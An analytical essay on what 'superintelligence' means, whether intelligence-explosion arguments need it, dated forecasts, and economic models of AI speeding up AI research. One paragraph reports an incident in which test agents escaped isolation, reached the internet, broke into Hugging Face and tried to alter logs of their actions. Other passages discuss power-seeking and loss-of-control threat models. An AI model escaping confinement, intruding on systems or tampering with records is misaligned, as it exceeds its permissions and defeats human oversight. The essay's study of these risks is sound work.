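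In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, published the essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He defines the term more by purpose than by ability, as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He rejects unbounded, highly autonomous systems and prefers systems for particular problems. One of his examples is a "medical superintelligence" that diagnoses illness at expert level. Testers could compare such a system with doctors, so the claim is comparative and fairly clear, despite the superlative word. The system would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because it covers only one field. Oddly, a machine that turned against people would no longer qualify under Suleyman's definition, but calling it something else would not make anyone safer.

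Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports that later that month his colleague Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told an audience at Harvard that superintelligence is already here, in the form of a collective system that regulates itself. This resembles Sullivan's 1998 view of firms and markets. So within a few weeks, two people at Microsoft had used the word for a product the company hoped to build and for a kind of system that is thousands of years old.

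Governments have also taken up the word. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reported in September 2026 that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Companies could introduce all of these before anyone builds a superintelligence or agrees on what one is, and even if they never build anything more capable than their present models. The accord's title could have said "advanced AI" without changing what the companies agreed to do.

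## Whether the argument needs the superlative

Most of the argument for a singularity still works with something more modest in place of "superintelligence", and several proponents have rewritten it that way since 2021. They usually still describe superintelligence as something that may come later, but they no longer start from it.

### Versions without superintelligence

In his 2021 blog series *The Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked when AI might automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He called such an AI PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". It could be a collection of programs instead of a single mind, and useless at anything research does not require. Karnofsky put the chance of AI with effects on this scale at more than 10 percent by 2036, about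 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

Karnofsky's definition still contains an "all", though it covers fewer activities than Good's. Research also involves recruiting patients for trials, repairing instruments and persuading committees to fund the work. The more of these tasks PASTA has to do, the closer it comes to a machine that can do nearly any job.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar change to the argument about danger in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The systems that worry him outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They also make plans in pursuit of goals, and they model well enough what power over people would do for those plans. Carlsmith then gave rough probabilities for six steps by 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it:

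- people can build such systems at a reasonable cost (65 percent)
- people have strong incentives to build them (80 percent)
- systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that seek it but still look attractive to use (40 percent)
- some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage (65 percent)
- this goes on until practically all of humanity has permanently lost its power (40 percent)
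- that outcome is an existential catastrophe (95 percent)

The product is about 5 percent, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. A reader who gives the third step 10 percent instead of 40 gets about 1.3 percent and can see that the disagreement is over that step. The numbers are carefully considered guesses, but an argument in this form is much easier to dispute than one about a machine that surpasses everyone at everything.

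William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, base their argument on the total amount of research effort. They estimate that AI research effort is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort. Once the two are about equal, the total would grow faster than it ever has, and they think a century of technological progress could follow in less than ten years. They expect new weapons, AI-assisted dictatorships and disputes about the moral status of machines to arrive in quick succession. People would have to make some decisions about these before a wiser AI existed to make them. The critics who pointed to bottlenecks in 1998 could still object that more thinking need not bring proportionately more technology.

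The most modest definition comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic speed-up of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition does not compare AI with people. The paper treats superhuman systems as a likely result, and notes that they might be superhuman in some fields of science but not at handling physical objects.

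The definition is also vague about how many months it allows. Chan and colleagues clearly mean more than a doubling of speed, since their worked example is a tenfold speed-up, in which a year's progress takes about five weeks. But they admit that it is "tricky" to say precisely what would count. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in November 2026 the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one year. A generous reader could count those twelve months as "months" and say that the explosion has begun.

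### What each conclusion requires

The table lists the conclusions that writers have drawn from superintelligence, each with the weakest ability that would be enough for it, assuming that the hardware exists and nobody stops the process. People named in the last column have argued for roughly that version. "Inference" marks an entry that follows from the published arguments but is not anyone's stated position.

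| Conclusion | Weakest sufficient ability | "All domains" needed? | Strong superhumanity needed? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines improve machines | Being good enough at AI design to help people make a better AI | No | No | Good, in 1959 |
| Research becomes much faster | Expert-level research, cheap enough to run in huge numbers | No, only what research requires | No | Karnofsky; MacAskill and Moorhouse; Chan and colleagues |
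| People make their last necessary invention | Matching people at invention, directly or through successors | Every field of invention, but nothing else | No | Inference |
| People lose control | Beating the people in charge at whatever their control depends on | No | No | Carlsmith; Chan and colleagues |
| One actor gains a decisive advantage | A lead over every rival in a field that settles conflicts | No | No | Bostrom; Chan and colleagues |
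| The future becomes much harder to foresee | Research that moves faster than forecasters can follow | No | No | Inference |
| Nobody can know anything about the future | None would be enough | It would not help | Vinge assumes it, but it is not enough | Inference |

A machine can help its designers without being more capable than they are. A program that finds a tenth of the errors in its successor's code has helped to improve it, and a laboratory would pay for that help. But a program that weak speeds up progress only slightly. Whether runaway improvement follows depends on the returns to research, and hardly at all on how the machine compares with people.

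A large number of AI researchers who are only as good as human experts can partly substitute for superior ones in making research much faster. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads or writes). In one test of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues put the plausible range at 2 million to 200 million.

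That calculation assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than present ones. It also counts only how much the researchers could write, although 20 million of them would have to share the computers on which they test their ideas. Chan and colleagues allow that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Quality could therefore matter, but only in one field, and expert level is already well above mediocre. They also point out that machines superior to people in general might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. If that is right, superintelligence is neither necessary for much faster research nor enough to guarantee it.

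Good's "last invention" claim requires machines to match people in every field of invention. If people could still design better artificial hands than any machine, they would have at least one more invention to make. Matching them is enough, because Good claimed only that people would no longer *need* to invent. Machines wouldn't have to match people at acting or consoling a friend. Even a first machine that could only design AI would turn out to have been the last necessary invention if its successors went on to master every other field, though nobody could be sure of that at the time.

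People can lose control of machines that outperform them at very few things. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI gave cybersecurity tests to roughly 1,200 AI agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. They then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. These agents did not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence or come close to meeting Good's.

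That loss of control was local and temporary. To make it last, a system would have to survive a determined effort to shut it down, and Carlsmith's list of tasks covers the skills it would need. A lasting loss of control could also happen more slowly and require less skill from the system. Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the work in AI research, they lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. Engineers who haven't read their own training code for three years may be unable to take the work back, even from a system that is no better at it than they once were.

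A decisive advantage, like Bostrom's superpowers, depends on how an actor compares with its rivals. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. Faster progress also makes a lead of the same length larger. If two companies are both moving at ten times today's pace, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at today's pace.

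Still, "a field that settles conflicts" is a demanding condition. A country that has lost all its computer networks to an attacker may still have nuclear missiles on submarines. The lead must also last. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project expect very fast progress, but in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* they think China could probably steal the recipe for an AI that replaces human researchers if an American company trained one soon. If a rival can copy the AI in a few weeks, the lead is decisive only if the leader uses it within those weeks.

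Minds of ordinary human quality would be enough to make the future harder to foresee if they worked fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the last hundred years of technological change happening in ten. At that pace, a ministry that took five years to write a plan for new technology would finish it after fifty years' worth of change.

### How far the process might go

A proponent of the older argument can reply that these weaker premises obscure how far the process might go. A government that expects AI to be as good as a human expert will probably rely on human experts to check its work. That may work for the first year, but if the systems then improve until no expert can follow their reasoning, the checks will fail, and a government that planned only for the first stage might not have time to devise others. Chan and colleagues already consider the reliable use of AI systems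 to oversee other AI systems an unsolved problem, and cite evidence that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

This is a good reason to keep discussing superintelligence as a possible result, but not to restore it as a premise. Arguing that a singularity can begin with less capable AI doesn't rule out that superintelligence might follow.

But the reply also points to a way the weaker versions can mislead. Any superintelligence in Bostrom's sense could do AI research at expert level, so AI that can do such research is at least as likely to arrive as superintelligence, and probably a good deal more likely. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that such AI arrives by some date and, if it does, a 40 percent chance that it leads to superintelligence by the same date. The chance of superintelligence by then is 24 percent. A writer who argues for the 60 percent and then describes the consequences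 of superintelligence makes them sound two and a half times as likely as they are on the writer's own numbers.

The AI Futures Project avoids this by naming the stages and forecasting each one separately. A company with an "automated coder" would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company with a "superhuman AI researcher" would rather dismiss its human researchers and rely on machines than employ the world's best researchers without AI. The next stage is an AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reserves "superintelligence" for an AI that is *much* better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

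The early stages are fairly clear because they describe a choice a company would make, but outsiders can't easily observe that choice if nothing forces the company to make it. A company might keep its researchers for legal reasons, or out of loyalty, long after it could do without them. The description of the last stage uses the familiar "much" and "virtually all" again, but by then readers will have had several chances to see whether the forecasters were right.

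### The record of dated predictions

Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century had clearly not come true by the end of 2000. The best programs could then beat anyone at chess but could not hold an ordinary conversation, so judging the forecast did not require a complete list of intellectual activities. A superlative forecast is harder to judge once machines can do most of those activities well, because the answer then depends on the few that remain.

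Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added a fixed window of 2005 to 2030 to keep his deadline from moving. Fixing the dates was admirable, and the window is still open. But the forecast is hard to prove wrong, because Vinge allowed four routes to superhuman intelligence. One is a computer interface so intimate that its user counts as superhumanly intelligent, and some enthusiasts would already say that of a programmer with a good AI assistant.

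Vinge also never treated the singularity as certain. In 1993 he described futures without it, and in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) presented it as one of several scenarios. He called it the scenario he had been "peddling for a long time" and admitted that it was a little extreme.

Kurzweil's date of 2029, for an AI that can do everything any human can, has the same difficulty as Good's definition. But he also made a bet about that year, and the bet has rules. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor each staked $10,000 on whether a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. Kapor bet that none would. Three judges interview the computer and three people for two hours each. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and do as well as at least two of the people when the judges rank how human the candidates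 seem.

The bet is much easier to settle than the forecast, but it tests something else. A program could pass by talking like an ordinary person for two hours and still be unable to do most people's jobs. His other date, 2045, is for a billionfold increase in intelligence. That prediction might remain unsettled after the date passes, because nobody has a unit for such an increase.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is far easier to check because it gives figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power, and describes AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. The title can mislead, however. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the scenario's co-authors, explains that project leader Daniel Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year for the intelligence explosion. His median estimate was already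 2028.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. On the quantitative measures, progress had been about 65 percent as fast as they had predicted. At that pace, the 21 months from AI 2027's publication to the start of 2027 become about 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become about 51. The climb to superintelligence would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July, they revised the 65 percent estimate to roughly 75 percent.

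The overall score depends a good deal on how it is calculated. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65 percent by grouping similar predictions, but a simple average of all predictions gives 75 percent. They had expected the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat their forecast. On METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete, progress was a third slower than the curve they originally published, but that curve contained an error, and progress matched the less steep corrected version.

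The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that many of these measures, such as benchmark scores and the construction of data centres, have little to do with what AI can do in the real world. The measure closest to the argument is how much AI speeds up AI research, and the real figure for that was only 17 percent of the predicted one. A co-author of the scenario answered that revenue had since overtaken their prediction. Revenue is relevant because customers don't pay for benchmark scores, but it is an indirect measure of whether AI speeds up research.

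The forecasters' dates moved later and then earlier. Their new model of December 2025 predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that by April Kokotajlo had moved his median for that stage from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported timelines that were slightly shorter still. The forecasters also acknowledged that it was unclear what length of task would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite length would.

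Then METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had caused a 1.7-fold speed-up, which moved the measure that had been furthest behind the scenario to about five months ahead of it. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This is a large change to base mainly on one report about one company. METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements among METR's researchers and passages that Anthropic removed.

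The new forecast will be easy to check at the end of 2027, except for its condition that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September, and The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among his supporters. If the predicted researcher does not exist by 2028, the forecasters can blame a slowdown, and others will have to judge whether it was substantial. Chalmers's "defeaters" make his prediction hard to check in the same way, though its deadline is centuries away.

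Sceptics have also made forecasts with dates, and some were right. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program would beat everyone at chess if it could only play chess. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue refuted this in 1997. That summer the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might take a hundred years or longer to beat people at Go. Nineteen years later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

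More recent misses came from people who expected powerful AI to arrive gradually. In early 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky, who expects more sudden progress, gave at least 16 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both men had thought this unlikely, so one event can't decide between their forecasts, but it counts somewhat in Yudkowsky's favour because he gave it at least twice the probability.

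In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR is right, that was too low. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably take a breakthrough large enough to break the existing trend. That forecast, also a cautious one, has not yet been resolved.

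Most of these forecasts named a specific task, so anyone can tell that they failed. A sceptic's claim that machines will never have real understanding is as hard to refute as Good's claim is to confirm. Hofstadter's mistake is especially relevant because he thought superhuman chess would require a general mind, and it didn't. This doesn't prove that a machine could do AI research without one, but it is a reason not to assume that a machine must be good at everything before it can be dangerous or useful at one thing.

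### Why nobody can confirm unpredictability in advance

Nobody can test the strongest form of Vinge's claim that the world after superintelligence is unpredictable until that world arrives and can be compared with forecasts of it. If forecasters disagree today, or novelists cannot imagine the period, that may only mean that nobody has found a good way to predict it yet.

The claim would be difficult to confirm even afterwards, because a thousand failed forecasts would not prove that every possible forecast had to fail. One well-founded success would refute it, and Nielsen's point about faster-than-light signals will very probably be such a success.

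Suppose there are ten possible futures, and believing in unpredictability means giving each a 10 percent chance. A rival forecaster gives gradual growth 60 percent and divides the rest equally among the other nine, at about 4.4 percent each. If gradual growth happens, the evidence favours the rival by six to one. Any other outcome favours unpredictability by only a little more than two to one. The claim of unpredictability can therefore gain support when rival forecasts keep failing, but only slowly, and not before the event.

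If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, a proponent also cannot know that people will lose control, that one company will dominate or that diseases will be cured. These are the conclusions that make people care about the subject. A writer who warns of extinction and also insists that the future is unknowable has to give up one of those claims. Yudkowsky and Soares keep the warning, and claim to know only who would win a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence.

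The milder claim, that the future becomes harder to foresee as progress speeds up, assumes much less. People can begin testing it now by collecting one-year forecasts about AI every year and checking whether they become less accurate. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up as large as the one the project inferred from METR's report in November. That fits the milder claim, but a faulty model or a faulty estimate by METR could also explain it. It could also be chance, since even with a good forecaster, about one in twenty-five events given a 4 percent chance should happen.

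## Whether better AI speeds up the making of better AI

Good, Chalmers, Karnofsky and the AI Futures Project disagree about how capable a machine must be to start an intelligence explosion, but they all assume that better AI speeds up the making of still better AI. Some feedback of this kind exists, since people at AI companies already use AI to write code, but its strength and duration are disputed.

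### How strong the feedback has to be

According to Bostrom's 2014 book, a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". *Against the singularity hypothesis* examines this relation in detail. Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Design effort doesn't depend on the machine's ability until the machine starts to help. It then rises with that ability, and the outcome depends on how quickly the work gets harder.

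One can put both effects into a single equation:

dI/dt = c × I^k

Here I is the machine's ability, dI/dt is how fast it rises, c is a constant, and k is the strength of the feedback. If effort is proportional to ability and recalcitrance stays the same, k is 1. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to the square root of ability, k is 0.5, and if it falls in inverse proportion to the square root, k is 1.5. Sandberg used this equation for the growth of knowledge. In the table, I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year.

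| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

With k at 0.5, ability takes about 8 years to double and almost 12 more to double again. With k at 1, it doubles about every 7 years. With k at 1.5, the first doubling takes 5.9 years, the second 4.1 and the third 2.9. At that rate of shortening, infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years.

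No machine can have infinite ability, so in the last column the equation must stop describing the machine at some point before year 20, and it can't be used to predict what happens that year. The equation treats c as constant, but c includes the number of chips, the electricity supply and the time an experiment takes. Between year 19 and late in year 20, ability would have to rise from 400 to 40,000, and one of these factors would probably hold it back long before that.

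In 1960, for example, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a curve of this kind for the world's population that reached infinity in 2026. Population growth had been speeding up when they wrote, but it later stopped doing so. The population is now about 8 billion, and *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

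Growth speeds up without additional outside help for as long as k stays above 1, which could be three years or thirty.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that intelligence is a single quantity and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow.

He begins by arguing that proponents need extraordinary evidence for their extraordinary claim that machines will become more intelligent than people by several orders of magnitude. Ordinary exponential growth would often be too slow to produce such an increase. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Intelligence grows much faster in Bostrom's worked example, doubling in 7.5 months, growing a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becoming infinite at 18.

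This is fair to Bostrom and Chalmers, but less fair to recent versions of the singularity hypothesis. *Rebooting the singularity* defends the hypothesis against its philosophical critics, and takes it to predict only a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. That prediction still needs evidence, but much less than Bostrom's and Chalmers's versions do.

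Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the careless fish near the surface are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the usual pace only because companies put far more people and money into research. Thorstad adds that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines doesn't remove it.

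Defenders of the argument can accept all of this. Their best reply is that chip companies had to hire their extra researchers, whereas self-improving software would supply its own. If a program becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many copies of it. Progress then speeds up as long as each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before. If the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much work, twice as many copies finish it in 70 percent of the time, but if it takes three times as much, they need 50 percent longer.

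By this standard, the chip figures are encouraging for proponents. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, so they doubled 21 or 22 times between 1971 and 2014. An eighteenfold increase in difficulty over that period is only about 14 percent per doubling. But the calculation assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and AI research may get harder much faster than chip design did.

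Thorstad's third reason is that one bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. He borrows a point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues: if nine tenths of a process can run faster and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. This is correct, but the limit still allows a large speed-up, such as the tenfold one in Chan and colleagues' example. So we would need to know how much of AI research can't be sped up.

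His fourth reason is physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, dense circuits overheat, and new chip factories cost billions. These facts count heavily against Kurzweil's curves, but an explosion could come from better software on existing chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress alone cut the training time needed to match the early language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Software must have a limit too, though nobody knows how far away it is.

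Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips increased about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

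That is a good answer to anyone who treats a chart of chip performance as a chart of intelligence. But whether progress is linear depends on the scale. In chess ratings, every 400 points added to a player's lead multiplies the odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The feedback depends on how much more AI research a better system gets done, which neither scale measures.

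The choice of scale also matters for Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom. Bostrom justified a recalcitrance that falls as intelligence rises by supposing that capacity had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad correctly replies that effort wasn't constant, citing the eighteenfold increase, but this correction alone barely changes Bostrom's result. The last doubling added more than a million times as many transistors as the first for eighteen times the effort, so the effort per transistor fell enormously. If intelligence grew in step with transistors, k would be about 1.8 instead of Bostrom's 2.

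The more damaging correction is that intelligence did not grow in proportion to the number of transistors. If each doubling of the transistor count added only the same amount of ability, the last gain took eighteen times as much effort as the first, and k is below 1. The same fifty years of chip-making can therefore support either side. Thorstad similarly objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person takes its evidence from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas.

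### Returns to software research

Economists who study AI research avoid the problem of putting intelligence on a scale by measuring algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to reach a given result. A program that does the same job with half the computing power is twice as efficient.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research and the supply of chips stayed the same. They conclude from past rates of progress that each improvement in AI could speed up the next, even as new ideas become harder to find. Two obstacles they discuss are that training a new system takes months and that testing ideas often takes a lot of computing. They reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing needed for both training and experiments,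 so these delays could shrink as the process continues.

That answer is reasonable if researchers keep running experiments of the same size. But companies have tended to spend the savings on bigger models, which makes the experiments bigger too.

In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means total progress at recent rates, including the part that came from more computing power, but software improvements alone would have to produce it.

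Their results depend on four quantities: how much faster software research becomes when the automated researchers start work, the returns to further research, how far software is from its limits, and how much effort is wasted when many researchers work in parallel. Higher returns make the acceleration last, but a nearby limit cuts it short however high the returns are. Davidson and Houlden say their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on earlier estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

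*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of improvement that such models often combine. More efficient AI does more research on the same computers, while more capable AI can do tasks that previously only people could do. In the model, research tasks are complements, so doing more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. For example, a company with a million programmers and nobody to choose the next project would spend most of its time waiting for decisions. Efficiency gains therefore help less and less, and the explosion requires capability gains that keep reducing the share of work left to people. The model omits shortages of computing power by design.

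### Whether computing power is the limit

Whitfill and Wu (2025) study that shortage in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* In their model, AI research needs both thinking, by people or machines, and computing power for experiments. The two are substitutes if more of one can make up for too little of the other. Otherwise they are complements, and a laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers but the same computers soon stalls for lack of computing power.

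Their condition for an explosion, assuming that AI can replace human researchers completely and that the supply of chips is fixed, depends on two further numbers. φ (phi) describes how past progress affects new progress, and is below 1 if ideas get harder to find. λ (lambda) describes how much additional progress comes from additional research effort, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. In terms of the growth equation, with algorithmic efficiency as the ability that grows:

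- if thinking and computing are substitutes, k = φ + λ
- if they are complements, k = φ

If φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.7, then k is 1.2 when the two inputs are substitutes, so progress accelerates, but only 0.5 when they are complements, so it does not. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that φ alone exceeds 1, because then a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends almost entirely on whether the inputs are substitutes.

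To find out, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek had spent their money between 2014 and 2024. Computing had become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If companies respond to such a change by buying much more computing per researcher, the two are probably substitutes. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, well above 1, the threshold for substitutes.

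They then tried a second version, which assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current AI models. Each calculation had become cheaper, but those models had grown so fast that one such experiment became more expensive relative to a salary. The estimate was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that more thinking is useless without more experiments.

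So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments have to grow with the models. There are also only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would have little effect on the results if the true ratio had stayed the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

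### A threshold of 15 percent

Cunningham and colleagues published the most direct attempt to work out whether k exceeds 1 in September 2026. They include economists from several universities, and the lead author works at METR, the organisation that later investigated Anthropic. They avoid having to know exactly how people, machines and computing combine, and multiply three responses instead:

- how much algorithmic efficiency improves when research effort grows
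- how much research effort, in effect, grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient

If the product is greater than 1, AI progress speeds up even when the supply of people and chips stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "self-sustaining acceleration".

For the first number they use 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. For the third they use 6.5, based on a gain of about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each doubling of efficiency. Nobody has measured the second number. For the product of the three to exceed 1, it must be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher has to make research at least 15 percent more productive.

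Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with productivity gains reported at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In Anthropic's own survey, its engineers said AI made them about four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be getting stronger.

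They call the calculation rough, and its conclusion depends heavily on how fast one thinks algorithms are improving. In the table, only that rate changes and their other figures stay the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18 percent |
| 3 times (the figure they use) | 15 percent |
| 3.5 times | 13 percent |
| 10 times | 7 percent |

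All four rates come from published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. At the highest rate, the engineers' 9 percent is above the threshold, and the conclusion reverses. But the engineers probably exaggerated. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over 16 points, that is 2 to 4 percent a point, which is below every threshold in the table. These per-point figures are also averages over more than a year, and the latest models may well add more per point than earlier ones did.

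A result above the threshold could also be temporary. Suppose a job has two parts that take 50 hours each, and AI can speed up only one. Cutting that part to an hour reduces the total from 100 hours to 51, and after that there is less than an hour left to save. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, because AI is better at the parts of the work where it can check its own results quickly. They also point out that some algorithmic improvements help only in larger models, so an explosion of ideas might be delayed until more computers are available.

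In their model, as in Chalmers's second argument, AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work. Revenue can provide a second kind of feedback, because a company that earns more from better AI can buy more chips and data. This feedback is slower because it depends on sales and construction, but it can continue the acceleration when software alone would not.

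### What AI companies and METR reported in 2026

Much of the evidence about AI doing AI research comes from companies that sell AI. They have the best data, but they also have an interest in the results. It isn't always clear whether that interest would lead them to overstate or understate AI's contribution, since a company may want both to impress investors and to avoid alarming regulators.

Anthropic's engineers shipped about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the company's own figures, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026). The article adds that the real gain in productivity is unclear. AI can write long programs where a short one would do, and in a study of experienced programmers in early 2025, it made them less productive.

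In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude at least does large parts under close direction. It doesn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that full autonomy would mean finding a problem, solving it, testing the solution and putting it into use without human involvement. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records.

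The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and nothing else changed, all the work together would still take 74 percent as long as before, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, if people spend the time they save checking its work.

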